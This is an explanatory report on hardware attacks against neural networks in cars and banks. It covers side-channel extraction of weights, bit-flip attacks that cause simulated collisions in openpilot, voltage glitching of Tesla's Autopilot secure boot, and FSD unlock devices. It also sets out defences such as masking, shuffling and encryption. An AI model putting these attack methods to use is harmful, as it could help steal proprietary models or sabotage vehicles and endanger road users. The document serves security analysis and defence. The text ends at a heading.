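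*GPUHammer*, *GPUBreach* and *GPUThor* report no tests on a car's computer or on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which use similar chips in robots and other machines. TechSpot reports that NVIDIA included Jetson in its 2025 advice to turn on ECC. That advice covered most of NVIDIA's recent product lines, so it isn't evidence that anyone has flipped bits on a Jetson.

An attacker would also need to run a program on the computer that drives the car. A car has no other customers renting time on its chips, and the carmaker normally decides what software it runs. An intruder with full privileges on that computer can change the network's weights directly and doesn't need Rowhammer. Rowhammer would help only an intruder with limited privileges, such as one who had broken into a less important program that uses the same memory as the driving network.

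## Can an attacker read the model out of the hardware?

An attacker who can flip bits still has to know which ones to flip, and Rakin and colleagues needed the network's weights to find them. Someone with a copy of the network can also design a misleading road sign or face photograph and test it on the copy before using it. Carmakers and banks therefore have reason to keep their weights secret, but the weights can leak through a side channel, usually the chip's power use or electromagnetic signal.

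### Guessing one weight at a time

The architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the layers, is easier to see than the weights. An attacker records the signal during one inference as a curve called a trace. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) shows a trace from a small GPU in which the network's two layers appear as separate blocks. The signal drops almost to zero between the stages of the calculation. The length and shape of the blocks are clues to what each layer does.

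A single weight has too small an effect to see in a trace, so the attacker tests guesses instead. They often assume that the signal grows with the number of 1s in the binary number the chip is handling. Suppose a secret weight is 3, 5 or 7, and the attacker feeds in the inputs 1, 3 and 5. Each guess predicts a different pattern of 1s in the product:

| Guess | Input 1 | Input 3 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
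| 3 | 11 (two) | 1001 (two) | 1111 (four) |
| 5 | 101 (two) | 1111 (four) | 11001 (three) |
| 7 | 111 (three) | 10101 (three) | 100011 (three) |
| Measured signal | 2.1 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

The measurements fit the guess of 3. On a real chip, other activity nearly hides the signal, so the attacker repeats this with thousands or millions of inputs and keeps the guess whose predictions correlate most closely with the measurements. This method, called correlation analysis, comes from attacks on encryption keys.

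The attacker can treat the weights separately because the chip adds up the products step by step:

s_j = s_(j−1) + w_j × x_j

Here x_j is an input, w_j its weight and s_j the running total. If the attacker knows the input and the previous total, only w_j is unknown. A filter with nine 16-bit weights has 2^144 possible combinations, but guessing one weight at a time takes at most 9 × 65,536 guesses, or about 590,000. With the first layer's weights, the attacker can calculate the inputs to the second layer and recover that layer's weights the same way. The attacker therefore has to know the network's inputs exactly, and a mistake in one weight can spoil later guesses.

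### From microcontrollers to GPUs

In *CSI NN* (2019), Batina, Bhasin and colleagues first used this approach to steal a network's weights. They attacked microcontrollers running at 20 and 84 MHz. They fed in known random inputs and recovered the layers, neurons, activation functions and weights without access to the training data, as they later summarised in *SCA Strikes Back*.

A microcontroller does one multiplication after another, which makes its signal fairly easy to interpret. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (2026) notes that most later attacks also targeted hardware that does little in parallel. It cites one study of a highly parallel accelerator, where the attack worked only in a simplified special case.

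GPUs are highly parallel, and before *BarraCUDA*, researchers had recovered only the architectures of neural networks from them. *BarraCUDA* targeted two NVIDIA Jetson boards. The researchers removed the heatsink and held a probe near the capacitors that supply the chip with power. They first practised on an identical board to learn when each weight affected the probe's signal. The network was a version of EfficientNet-B0, a widely used image classifier.

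| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Weight format | FP16 | INT8 |
| Traces needed | Up to 20 million | Up to 3 million |
| Time to collect them | 10 days | 1 day |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, in two layers | 316, in one layer |

After another day or two of aligning the traces, each weight took five or six minutes to calculate. The network has millions of weights. At six minutes each, calculating one million would take about 11 years on one machine, although an attacker could divide the work among many machines. The researchers said that they lacked the resources to extract the full model, but that a well-funded company or state would have them.

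The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew the architecture, and they used random weights instead of trained ones, which later turned out to matter. On the Orin Nano they stopped at the first layer because in later layers the GPU combines four 8-bit weights in one step. An attacker would have to guess all four together, from over 4 billion possibilities, or find inputs that cancel out three of them. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, which doesn't help a carmaker whose customers own the hardware.

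Modern GPUs do most of their neural network arithmetic in Tensor Cores, circuits built for multiplying blocks of numbers. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to extract weights from Tensor Cores, on an Orin Nano. It improved the predictions by modelling the power use of a whole group of 32 parallel threads and by combining several calculations that used the same weight. The test network had only two layers of 32 small filters.

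*Kraken* also detected signals from an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, as it ran a language model a metre away behind glass. This was an exploratory test of what leaks at a distance, far short of copying such a model from across a room. Recovering even one weight can still merit a paper, as in *Guess My Weight* (2026), which describes an attack that recovers a single 32-bit weight from power measurements.

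### A 99.91% result that leaves out the weights

*TPUXtract* (2024) reports 99.91% accuracy in an attack on Google's Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator for small devices. In a North Carolina State University press release, Shipman describes this as recreating a stolen AI model with that accuracy.

But the figure refers to hyperparameters, the settings that define each layer, such as its type and the size of its filters. The attack identifies one layer at a time by comparing the measured signal with signals from candidate layers. It can therefore handle networks it has not encountered before, and the researchers tested it on MobileNet V3, Inception V3 and ResNet-50, all large image classifiers. The attacker recovers the network's structure accurately, but none of the numbers that training produced. An earlier study, *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU* (2024), also used electromagnetic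 and timing signals to tell architectures apart.

A thief who has only the network's settings still needs the training data and computing power to make a working copy, as *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) points out. However, the settings reveal the architecture, which *BarraCUDA* assumed the attacker already knew. They may also reveal which public model a company started from.

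In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues attacked the same kind of chip, but to recover the network's input. They mention biometric features and medical images as data at risk. If a bank checks customers' faces on a device, such an attack would breach their privacy even if the model stayed secret.

### Why a whole network is so much harder

*BarraCUDA* predicted that attacking more layers would not require more traces. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), three of whom had also worked on *BarraCUDA*, found the opposite in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*. They simulated the attack on complete, trained networks and gave the attacker noise-free measurements. Under these conditions, fewer than ten traces are enough to recover a key for AES, the standard encryption cipher. For a small image classifier with eight layers and about 550,000 weights, even 150,000 traces did not reveal every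 weight exactly.

One reason is rounding. FP16 numbers just above 8 are about 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.002 or 0.003 to a running total of 8 leaves it at 8, and the attacker can't distinguish two weights that give these products. The other reason is that later layers receive less varied values, because a classifier reduces many different pictures to a few answers and ReLU turns many activations into 0. Testing guesses works only if the inputs vary enough for different guesses to lead to different predicted signals.

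The same rounding also makes many small errors harmless, so a thief only needs an approximate copy. A copy of the eight-layer network made from 5,000 noise-free traces was about as accurate as the original. VGG-11, which has 11 layers, needed 20,000 traces. 200,000 traces were not enough to copy the 21-layer ResNet-18, and the computing for that attempt cost over $5,000. The number of traces needed grew roughly exponentially with depth.

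Noise makes copying a network much harder. With a noise level of 4 on the simulation's scale, copying the eight-layer network took about 200,000 traces, and at 16 even 800,000 were too few. Qaiss and colleagues estimated the noise in *BarraCUDA*'s physical measurements at 850. With that much noise and 12.24 million traces, they recovered only 33.9% of the weights in the first layer of a trained EfficientNet-B0 and 1.74% in the second.

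The two papers' findings about what the GPU leaks are compatible. Qaiss and colleagues reproduced results like *BarraCUDA*'s when they used random weights and supplied the true earlier values at every step, as that experiment had done. A real attacker has to work with trained weights and with any mistakes they made in earlier steps. The estimate of 850 is indirect, though, and better probes or *Kraken*'s methods might reduce the number of traces. Qaiss and colleagues left integer networks, which they thought might be easier to copy, for future work. This gap is important because many small devices use integers.

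A partial copy is still useful, especially to an attacker who wants to mislead the network rather than sell it. The attacker can tell where the extraction starts to fail, because the best guess no longer stands out from the others. They can then keep the layers recovered before that point and train the rest on their own data. In the simulations, the more layers the attacker recovered, the fewer training pictures they needed and the more often deceptive inputs designed on the copy fooled the original.

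### Hiding the numbers

Masking splits each secret number into random parts. If the secret is 3, the chip might handle it as 7 and −4 in one inference and as −2 and 5 in the next. Either part alone is random, so its signal has no fixed relationship to the secret. The attacker would have to combine measurements of both parts, which is called a second-order attack and usually takes many more traces.

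Dubey and colleagues built a masked network for reading handwritten digits on an FPGA. Its weights were limited to +1 and −1, and it used a binary form of masking. Its area-time product (chip area multiplied by running time) was 5.4 times that of the unprotected design, and a faster adder reduced this to 4.7 times. The protected network showed no first-order leakage over millions of traces. A version with half the area-time product began to leak after 270,000 traces.

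Shuffling changes the order of the calculations, so the attacker doesn't know which weight a given moment in the trace belongs to. Dubey and colleagues added it to their masked design by starting each layer at a randomly chosen neuron. They estimate that this multiplies the number of traces needed by the square of the number of neurons in a hidden layer, or about a million for their layers of 1,010 neurons. In tests, the combined design resisted second-order analysis for at least 3 million traces. Shuffling seems to add much less overhead than masking, since this version needs little more than a random starting point for each layer.

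Neither masking nor shuffling is easy to add to an accelerator already on sale. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) explain that masking needs different circuits, while shuffling assumes that the chip does its calculations one after another. For the Edge TPU, they instead trained several versions of every layer, with different weights but about the same accuracy. The device picks a version of each layer at random for every inference. A ten-layer network with three versions of each layer would have 3^10, or 59,049, combinations.

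This changed accuracy by less than 1%, but the model's size and running time grow in proportion to the number of versions. A camera that has to analyse a fixed number of pictures per second might not have the extra time. The strongest setting brought the signal below a standard statistical threshold for detecting leakage in most but not all of the network. That is good evidence of less leakage, but a network can pass this test and still be vulnerable to a more elaborate attack.

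### Double Strike

Approximation seemed to offer protection with less overhead, because it makes the chip do less work. MACPruning, a defence Ding and colleagues presented in 2025, randomly skips some of the less important pixels in the first layer but always keeps the important ones, so accuracy falls only slightly. An attacker can't tell which products have gone into the running total, and in theory the number of traces needed grows exponentially.

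In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) broke this defence on a small ARM microcontroller. The program has to check whether each pixel is important and whether to skip it, and the result changes which instructions run next. Important, processed and skipped pixels therefore leave patterns of different lengths and shapes in the trace. The researchers used these patterns to label every step, then cut out the steps for unimportant pixels and joined the remaining pieces, after which ordinary correlation analysis worked again.

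The researchers targeted the first eight weights of each neuron in the first layer and recovered 96% of the important ones. By exploiting another, unintended leak from the processor, they could also recover up to 100% of the unimportant weights they targeted. They think rewriting the program without these checks would not be enough, and they outline an attack on that version, which is possible because the defence still treats important pixels differently from the rest.

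Ding and colleagues had not released their code, so Casalino and colleagues attacked their own reconstruction of it. They also used a simple network and assumed that the attacker knows the program in detail. But a bigger network wouldn't remove the flaw, which comes from the principle of always processing the important pixels. *Double Strike* doesn't affect masking or ordinary shuffling, which don't sort weights by importance.

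### Stealing a driving model

A car's owner, or a rival with a scrapped unit, has the unlimited physical access that these attacks need. But the network would be deeper than any that researchers have extracted in full, and the chip may be running several programs at once. The attacker would also have to know the exact numbers entering the network, which would require a way to feed in or record the camera's pictures digitally.

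Software access avoids all these problems. In *Tessera* (2026), a program running on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a more powerful relative of *BarraCUDA*'s boards, read every weight of three networks from main memory without exploiting any flaw. This normally takes administrator rights, which the owner of a development board has but the owner of a car usually doesn't. An attacker may be able to get them by defeating secure boot with a voltage glitch. Researchers who broke into a car's computer have copied model files from it. Breaking into the computer is therefore a more realistic way to steal a driving model's weights than measuring the chip for weeks.

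*Tessera* proposes keeping the weights encrypted in memory and decrypting them only inside the accelerator, which would block this kind of copying. But the accelerator still has to multiply by the decrypted weights, so side channels would become more attractive to a determined rival.

### Stealing a fraud model

A fraudster can't normally hold a probe to a server in a bank's data centre, and even measuring its signal from a metre away, as in *Kraken*, would require someone in the room. Dubey and colleagues note that an attacker might measure power remotely on an FPGA shared with strangers. But the attacker would still need to know the network's inputs, and an outsider doesn't see everything that the bank feeds into it.

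The usual alternative is to submit many inputs, record the model's answers and train a copy to give the same ones. Dubey and colleagues wrote in 2021 that side channels need far fewer queries than mathematical methods for recovering weights from a model's answers. That comparison is harder to defend for a GPU, since *BarraCUDA* used 20 million traces. According to Qaiss and colleagues, the mathematical methods are limited to fairly small, simple networks that calculate with very precise numbers, typically 64-bit.

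A fraudster doesn't need exact weights and may only want to know which payments get through. They can find out by querying the model, but each query is a real payment attempt that uses up money or a stolen card and returns little more than "approved" or "declined". The bank can also limit the number of attempts, which it can't do to someone measuring a chip they own. Querying is still more practical for an outsider because it requires no access to the hardware.

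A face check that runs on the customer's own phone is different because the attacker has the chip, can choose the pictures and can run the check as often as the app allows. The attacker may also have much less to steal if the bank adapted a public model. *Kraken* cites low-rank adaptation, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. An attacker who has downloaded the public model needs only the additional weights. But the attacker would probably first try to copy the model from the app's files, and use a probe only if the phone kept the weights encrypted.

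## How exposed are the computers that drive cars?

An attacker who wants to change or steal a driving network can achieve more by breaking into the car's computer than by disturbing or measuring the network's calculations. Researchers have broken into Tesla's Autopilot computer with voltage glitches. Some owners have also tricked their Teslas into driving themselves in countries that haven't approved self-driving, without altering the network. Most research on faults in the network itself has used simulated traffic, where random faults rarely caused a crash but carefully chosen ones often did.

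### Glitching the start-up check

In a car's computer, secure boot is a chain of checks. A program built into the chip checks the signature on the first piece of software it loads, that software checks the next piece, and so on up to the programs that drive the car. An attacker who defeats the first check can replace everything after it, including the later checks.

Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues at TU Berlin (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, attacked NVIDIA's Tegra X2, a chip found in some Tesla driving computers and in the entertainment systems of some Mercedes and Hyundai cars. The chip contains a hidden loader, meant for NVIDIA's own tests, that runs any program it receives. A fuse setting disables the loader in chips on sale, and the chip reads this setting each time it starts. The researchers disturbed the power supply during that check, and the chip switched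 the loader on. Their first success took about eight hours of automated attempts. Once they knew when to disturb the power, it usually took less than two seconds.

The researchers could then run their own code with the highest privileges, and they copied the chip's start-up program and the keys that decrypt the software it loads next. NVIDIA repeated the experiments, confirmed the weakness and said its newer Tegra chips include countermeasures. A software update can't easily protect the older chips, because the start-up program is part of the silicon.

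The researchers attacked a developer kit, not a car, and by then Tesla had stopped putting this chip in new models. A timeline in *Glitching AP4*, by Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues, shows the chip in the Autopilot computers that Tesla introduced in 2016 and 2017. The 2019 version has two chips that Tesla designed.

In a 2023 talk at an event of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, researchers explained how they had gained full control of Tesla's Autopilot computer by voltage glitching. According to the abstract, they could extract any code and user data from it. They also extracted a key, unique to each device, that the computer uses to identify itself to Tesla's servers.

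Kühnapfel and colleagues describe the same kind of attack on Hardware 4, the version from 2023. Tesla signs its software with keys that trace back to one root certificate. The chip permanently stores a short fingerprint of this certificate. At start-up, a small security processor reads the certificate from flash memory, calculates its fingerprint and compares it with the stored one. The researchers put their own certificate in the flash memory and glitched the processor's power supply during the comparison. When the glitch worked, the chip accepted their certificate, so any software they had signed passed the later checks.

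The glitch worked 292 times in 60,083 attempts, or about once in 206. That is a much lower rate than on the Intel stick, where single pulses made networks collapse in 18% to 31% of trials. But the computer restarts after a failure, and the equipment made about 33 attempts a second, so a success came roughly every six seconds. The computer goes through the same steps at every start, so an attacker can learn when to send the glitch. Someone trying to make a moving car misread a stop sign has only a few attempts, and the right moment depends on the road.

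These figures come from a single chip, but they are good evidence that the attack is practical on a lab bench, especially since the main equipment was a cheap hobbyist microcontroller board. Kühnapfel and colleagues found no new protection against glitches in Hardware 4 compared with Hardware 3, although they had to remove more components from the Hardware 4 board.

Tesla had protected the network's weights separately. The car downloads them encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only in the accelerator's secure memory. However, the decryption key also passes through the memory of another processor on the chip, and the researchers list it among the things an attacker can extract. Two deeper keys seem safe, because the hardware uses them without placing them in ordinary memory. Kühnapfel and colleagues conclude that glitching threatens Tesla's intellectual property, "especially weights".

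### What an intruder can do with the computer

A fault in one calculation produces one wrong answer, which the attacker usually can't choose. An attacker who controls the whole computer can decide what it does from then on. Bittner and colleagues give the example of changing how a car reacts to people in its path. The attacker could also install a network with a backdoor, without having to find 84 weak memory cells in the right places.

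An attacker can also copy what the computer stores, including the weights, which are presumably the same in every car with the same software version. Each car has a different key that identifies its computer to Tesla's servers, so stealing one would let the attacker impersonate only that car.

Some of the people who want this access are trying to make driving safer. According to the abstract of the 2023 talk, Tesla's protections keep outsiders from camera recordings and sensor data that could help them investigate crashes. Kühnapfel and colleagues also mention investigations of privacy violations, and warn that outsiders are losing the opportunity to do this kind of analysis.

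Altered software may not run after a restart, because the chip repeats its check every time it starts and would reject the attacker's certificate without another glitch. Bittner and colleagues suggest a hardware implant, a small circuit left on the board that repeats the glitch at each start. Hackers have already built one for the Nintendo Switch, a games console with an earlier Tegra chip. The implant would add a few seconds to start-up, which might not attract attention.

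To fit an implant, someone has to open the car, take out the computer and solder parts to it. An owner or a repair shop could do this. A passer-by with a few minutes would not have time, but might be able to swap the whole computer for one prepared earlier if the rest of the car accepted it.

### Owners who unlock self-driving

Many Tesla owners want to use Full Self-Driving, the company's most advanced driver-assistance system, but can't, even though their cars have the hardware for it. Tesla builds the same driving computer into its cars worldwide and uses software to block the system where regulators haven't approved it. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving requires a human driver to supervise it.

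According to Teslarati's *Tesla hits FSD hackers with surprise move* (2026), owners have bypassed this block with modules that cost about €500 and plug into the CAN bus, the network that links a car's electronic control units. The modules send false messages that make the car behave as if the function were approved. Some sellers claim that their devices work on Hardware 3 and Hardware 4, and that unplugging them restores the original settings.

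These devices don't glitch a chip, flip a bit or change a weight, so the network makes the same calculations as it would in a car authorized to use it. The risk is that the system may misread the road in a car or country for which nobody has approved it, even though it's working as Tesla designed it to. Plugging in a device from an unknown maker adds another risk, because the CAN bus also carries messages for steering and braking.

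In April 2026, Tesla began to detect the devices remotely and switch off Full Self-Driving in the affected cars. Teslarati collected reports of this from Europe, China, Japan, South Korea and the UK. Some owners permanently lost the function, even though they had paid for it. Teslarati also says that over 100,000 owners "reportedly" installed such devices in China alone, but it gives no source. The number is therefore weak evidence of how common the practice is in China and no evidence of a worldwide total.

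The largest known police case is in Seoul. The transport ministry asked police to investigate in April 2026, and Mint's *Tesla FSD crackdown* (2026) dates the police announcement to 27 October. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Police book 80 people for illegally activating Tesla’s Full Self-Driving mode* gives the most detail. Police seized 21 devices. One suspect had bought a European device and plugged it into their own Tesla, and another, who works in IT, had built one using information from the code-sharing website GitHub. The suspects had also exchanged tips on stopping the car from recording that Full Self-Driving had been active. If convicted, they could be fined up to 20 million won (about $15,000) or imprisoned for up to two years.

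News outlets disagree on what happened to the 80 people. Korea JoongAng Daily says police "booked" them, and Tom's Hardware's *South Korea clamps down on Tesla drivers* says the authorities "identified" them. SlashGear's *80 Tesla Owners Arrested For Allegedly 'Jailbreaking' Full Self-Driving Mode* says they were arrested, Infobae's *Usuarios de Tesla que activaron la conducción autónoma con dispositivos piratas* (2026) says they were detained, and Mint uses both "booked" and "arrested". "Booked" is probably right, since the Korean newspaper is closest to the case. Korean police can book suspects, which means opening a formal case against them, without taking them into custody.

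The number of cars affected makes the motive easy to understand. Of 229,311 Teslas on Korean roads in August 2026, only 47,458 could legally use Full Self-Driving. Those cars were built in the United States, and a trade agreement exempts them from Korean safety certification. The Model 3 and Model Y come from Shanghai and haven't passed that certification.

The Seoul case supports both the view that owners mainly attack their own cars to unlock something and the objection that attackers prefer easy methods. Before working on Autopilot, the researchers behind the 2023 talk had attacked the hardware of Tesla's entertainment computer and temporarily activated paid features. The Seoul suspects didn't need such an attack because they could plug in a device that works in many cars and that buyers don't have to understand.

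### One metre per frame

A driving network can give a wrong output without causing a crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second (108 km/h) and its camera takes 30 frames a second. A fault that affects one frame lasts for one metre of travel. If the network misses a stationary obstacle in that frame and detects it in the next, the car starts braking one metre late.

Whether one metre matters depends on how much room the car has. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, express this as a safety margin:

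δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is the distance the car can travel before hitting something, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. If an obstacle is 95 metres ahead, δ is 95 − 75 = 20 metres, so the car can fail to detect the obstacle in 20 frames in a row and still stop in time. If the obstacle is 77 metres ahead, the car can fail to detect it in only two.

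A corrupted weight affects every frame. In three seconds, the computer processes 90 frames and the car travels 90 metres. The fault may cause no harm while the road is clear, but use up the safety margin as soon as an obstacle appears.

Most driving systems don't act on a single frame anyway. They track each object over time, predicting where it should be and correcting the prediction with the new measurement. In a simple tracker,

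new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

where K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the tracker trusts each measurement. Suppose K is 0.2 and the car in front stays 40 metres ahead. A fault makes the network report 80 metres in one frame, so the estimate rises to 48. Ten normal frames later, the estimate is back to 40.9. With a corrupted weight that makes the network report 80 metres every time, the estimate reaches 75.7 metres after ten frames, a third of a second. Tracking therefore gives good protection against a single wrong frame and very little against a lasting error.

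Sensor fusion, which combines measurements from different sensors, can help with lasting errors too. If the radar still measures 40 metres and the camera data gives a different distance, the mismatch is a sign that the camera data may be wrong. This works only if the fault is in one sensor's data and not in the fused result, and a car that relies on cameras has fewer kinds of measurement to compare.

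### Random faults and chosen faults

Jha and colleagues tested how much these protections help. Their tool, DriveFI, injected faults into two complete driving systems in a simulator, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo 3.0. They counted a hazard when the car came within a metre of an obstacle ahead or left its lane.

Jha and colleagues found no hazards in about 5,000 experiments with random faults. Of 2,400 random faults in the GPU running DriveAV, 1.9% silently changed the commands to the throttle, brakes or steering, but the car recovered each time. Another 7.35% made the driving software crash or hang. The researchers expected a backup system to take over in those cases.

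The researchers give several reasons for the lack of accidents. The software recalculates its decisions many times a second, so a brief error often disappears before it reaches the wheels. Sensor fusion and tracking correct some errors, and a controller smooths out sudden changes in the commands. DriveAV also has a separate network that detects drivable space, which can keep the car away from an obstacle that the main network has misidentified.

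The car can also correct a mistake after making it. In one experiment, researchers corrupted DriveAV's throttle command for 30 frames in a row, about four seconds at the simulator's rate. The car sped up, then braked enough to compensate. Apollo received 30 faulty throttle commands at a worse moment and didn't have enough time to stop.

Brief faults very rarely made the GPU misidentify an object, but in a few of those cases the error persisted, once for eight frames. At 7.5 frames a second, that is just over a second, in which a car at motorway speed travels about 32 metres.

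DriveFI then used a statistical model of the driving system to predict which faults, at which moments, would reduce the safety margin below zero. It found 561 in less than four hours, whereas testing every possibility would have taken 615 days. When the researchers tested these faults on Apollo, 460 (82%) caused a hazard, nearly always an accident involving a pedestrian. Only 68 of 7,200 frames were dangerous, including those when the system first detected a pedestrian and when it began to brake.

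The difference between zero and 82% is partly due to the kind of fault. In the GPU experiments, the researchers corrupted individual values inside the chip. For the chosen faults, they directly replaced a result in Apollo's software, for example by deleting an obstacle or setting the throttle to maximum. They didn't show that a bit flip or glitch could produce these errors, so the 82% is better evidence of what an intruder who controls the computer could do than of what someone holding a coil near the chip could do.

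### Two bits in openpilot

A more recent study, *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), did alter weights. It tested openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes under a driver's supervision. The researchers connected openpilot to a traffic simulator and flipped two bits in the 32-bit floating-point weights of its main network. The car began each run at 35 miles an hour, 50 metres behind another vehicle.

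They chose the bits with a step-by-step search like that of Rakin and colleagues, but searched only the 100 weights that most influenced the predicted path. They kept the flips that pushed the path furthest in the desired direction, such as forwards or to the left. Most of these flips were in exponent or sign bits, as expected from floating-point arithmetic. The table shows how often a collision followed.

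| Flipped bits | Time of the flips | Forward collisions | Side collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 0% |
| Two at random | Random | 0% | 0% |
| Two found by search | Random | 21.5% | 59% |
| Two found by search | Dangerous moment | 24.5% | 61% |

Choosing which bits to flip mattered much more than choosing when to flip them. This makes sense for weights, because a bit flipped at a harmless moment is still flipped when a dangerous moment comes. It also makes defense harder, since an attacker who can alter weights doesn't need to track what is happening on the road.

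However, that comparison makes random flips look safer than they are, because Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits at random, while their search could also choose exponent bits. If the random flips could have landed on any bit of the 32-bit weights, some runs would probably have hit a top exponent bit and failed badly.

Zhao and colleagues chose double flips because the common form of ECC can't correct two flips in the same block. It would still detect them, and it would correct two flips in different blocks. This attack therefore needs memory without ECC, or a driving system that keeps running after a detected error.

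In a newer version of openpilot with a redesigned network and 16-bit weights, two chosen bit flips caused forward collisions in 27.5% of runs and no side collisions, so the method isn't limited to one network. The test covered only two traffic situations and faults that made the car accelerate, so it doesn't show that the new version is safer.

The simulations also left out the human driver, who is supposed to take over when a system like openpilot fails. When faults hit the chosen bits at a dangerous moment, the collision followed in about five seconds on average, or about three for steering faults. An attentive driver could prevent some of these collisions, but one who had come to trust the system might not react in time.

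Full Self-Driving also relies on the driver as its fallback in Korea, where Tesla certified it as a system that the driver must supervise at all times. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving rolls out in Korea as authorities stress driver liability* (2025) quotes a user who said they got no warning when they let go of the wheel while looking ahead. A driver in that position may see the danger but needs extra time to take hold of the wheel. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it depends on backup hardware and software.

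### When the computer misses frames

An attacker may find it easier to stop the chip than to make it give a particular wrong answer. Pulses at the Intel stick's vulnerable spot, for instance, often crashed it. In a car, a short interruption means missing camera frames. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports how well a driving system copes with them, based on tests that ran the driving software on NVIDIA Jetson boards connected to a traffic simulator, at ten frames a second. The table shows the percentage of successful runs by the share of frames lost.

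| Manoeuvre | 1% lost | 2% lost | 5% lost | 10% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

Losing one frame in ten hardly affected the car when it was following another vehicle, but made it fail almost half the time when overtaking. An attack that only slows the computer down could be dangerous in some situations, even if all its outputs are correct. But the researchers caused these losses by delaying the camera data, not by attacking the chip. A crashed accelerator might lose many frames in a row, which is easier for the car to detect but leaves it without new information for longer.

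### Models that go straight from camera to action

Apollo and DriveAV divide driving among several programs, which accounts for much of their fault tolerance. Some newer systems use a vision-language-action model, a single large network that takes in images and text and directly produces movements. A carmaker that removes the separate tracking and planning programs may also remove some of the steps that could filter out an error.

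The first evidence on bit flips in such models comes from robot arms. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) altered 8-bit weights in several of these models. One model completed 88% of a set of simulated tasks before the attack. After three chosen flips, it failed all 50 attempts, but after 300 random flips it still succeeded 80% of the time. On other sets of tasks, between one and five chosen flips were enough.

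Models that use flow matching, a method that refines random numbers into a movement over several steps, were harder to disable. Disabling them took about 100 to 300 chosen bit flips. On a real robot arm, 100 flips reduced one such model from 14 successes in 20 attempts to none.

Gao and colleagues made all these changes in software and assumed an attacker who knows the weights and faces no effective error correction (ECC). They say they aren't claiming that Rowhammer could achieve their figure of 100 to 300 flips. The smaller attacks are closer to what researchers have managed in real memory, but an attacker would still need weak memory cells in exactly the right places.

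A robot arm with a damaged network starts each movement from where the last wrong one left it, so small errors can build up. The same can happen in a car if the fault is in the network's weights. The car in Jha and colleagues' experiments could correct its speed because the rest of the driving system still worked normally.

No one appears to have published a test of chip faults in a vision-language-action model that drives a car. *When and How Severely* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested such a model, Alpamayo R1, on 1,996 recordings of real driving. It added noise and fog to the camera images and changed their brightness, but didn't alter the chip or the weights. The robot results are a reason to run the same test with bit flips. They can't be used to predict how many flips a driving model would tolerate, because even among the robot models the number varied from one to about 300.

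### Has a hardware attack caused a crash?

None of these experiments put a faulty network in control of a car on a public road, and the reports of the Seoul case mention no accident. Zhao and colleagues write that faults like those they study have "already been implicated in real-world incidents", but the three sources they cite don't show this for driving networks. One is a 2013 article about a Toyota case that involved neither a neural network nor an attacker. The other two, one of which is *GPUHammer*, are papers on laboratory attacks.

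Jha and colleagues compare one of their simulated accidents with a real, fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot. After the vehicle in front changed lanes, the Tesla accelerated and recognised the next vehicle too late. They attribute the crash to a design problem in how the system recognised objects, but suggest that a hardware fault could have the same result. Investigators might find it hard to tell if a fault had caused such a crash, because the car would still have driven into something it failed to recognise, and a restart could have erased the faulty weights.

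## How exposed are the neural networks that banks run?

Banks keep their fraud networks on machines that few outsiders get near, whereas carmakers hand their driving computers to customers. Thieves do break into cash machines, and one gang hid a small computer inside a bank, but they wanted cash and a way into the bank's systems. Banks are more exposed when they rent servers, because the cloud operator's staff can physically open the machines. In 2025, researchers used a device that cost less than €50 to defeat some of the encryption meant to keep those staff out.

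### Who can touch the machines

A neural network that scores card payments has to answer in a fraction of a second, because the shop is waiting. Many large banks approve payments on a mainframe, a central computer built to handle huge numbers of transactions without stopping. Telum, a mainframe processor that IBM announced in 2021, has an accelerator on the same chip as its processor cores, so the bank can score a payment without sending the data to another machine. To glitch that accelerator, an attacker would have to get into the data centre and open a running mainframe, and would have trouble finding a spare one to practise on.

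A loan application can wait a few seconds for a score, so it matters less where the bank runs the scoring model. Such models often run on GPU servers, which the bank may own or rent.

| Where the network runs | Typical task | Who can touch the hardware | Who can run programs there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainframe | Scoring payments as they happen | Data-centre staff, the maker's engineers | The bank's own staff |
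| The bank's GPU servers | Fraud and credit models | Data-centre staff, repair contractors | The bank's own staff |
| Rented cloud machines | Fraud and credit models | The operator's staff and contractors | The bank, the operator, sometimes other customers |
| Cash machines and shop terminals | Usually none | Anyone who can open the casing | The bank or its suppliers, and anyone who installs malware |
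| The customer's phone | Checking faces and documents | The customer, or a thief | The customer |

Other customers of a bank's cloud provider are a danger mainly if they share a chip with the bank, as in the Rowhammer attacks on GPUs. Cash machines and shop terminals rarely contain a fraud-detection network, because they normally send each transaction to the bank's central systems for approval.

### Cash machines and a hidden computer

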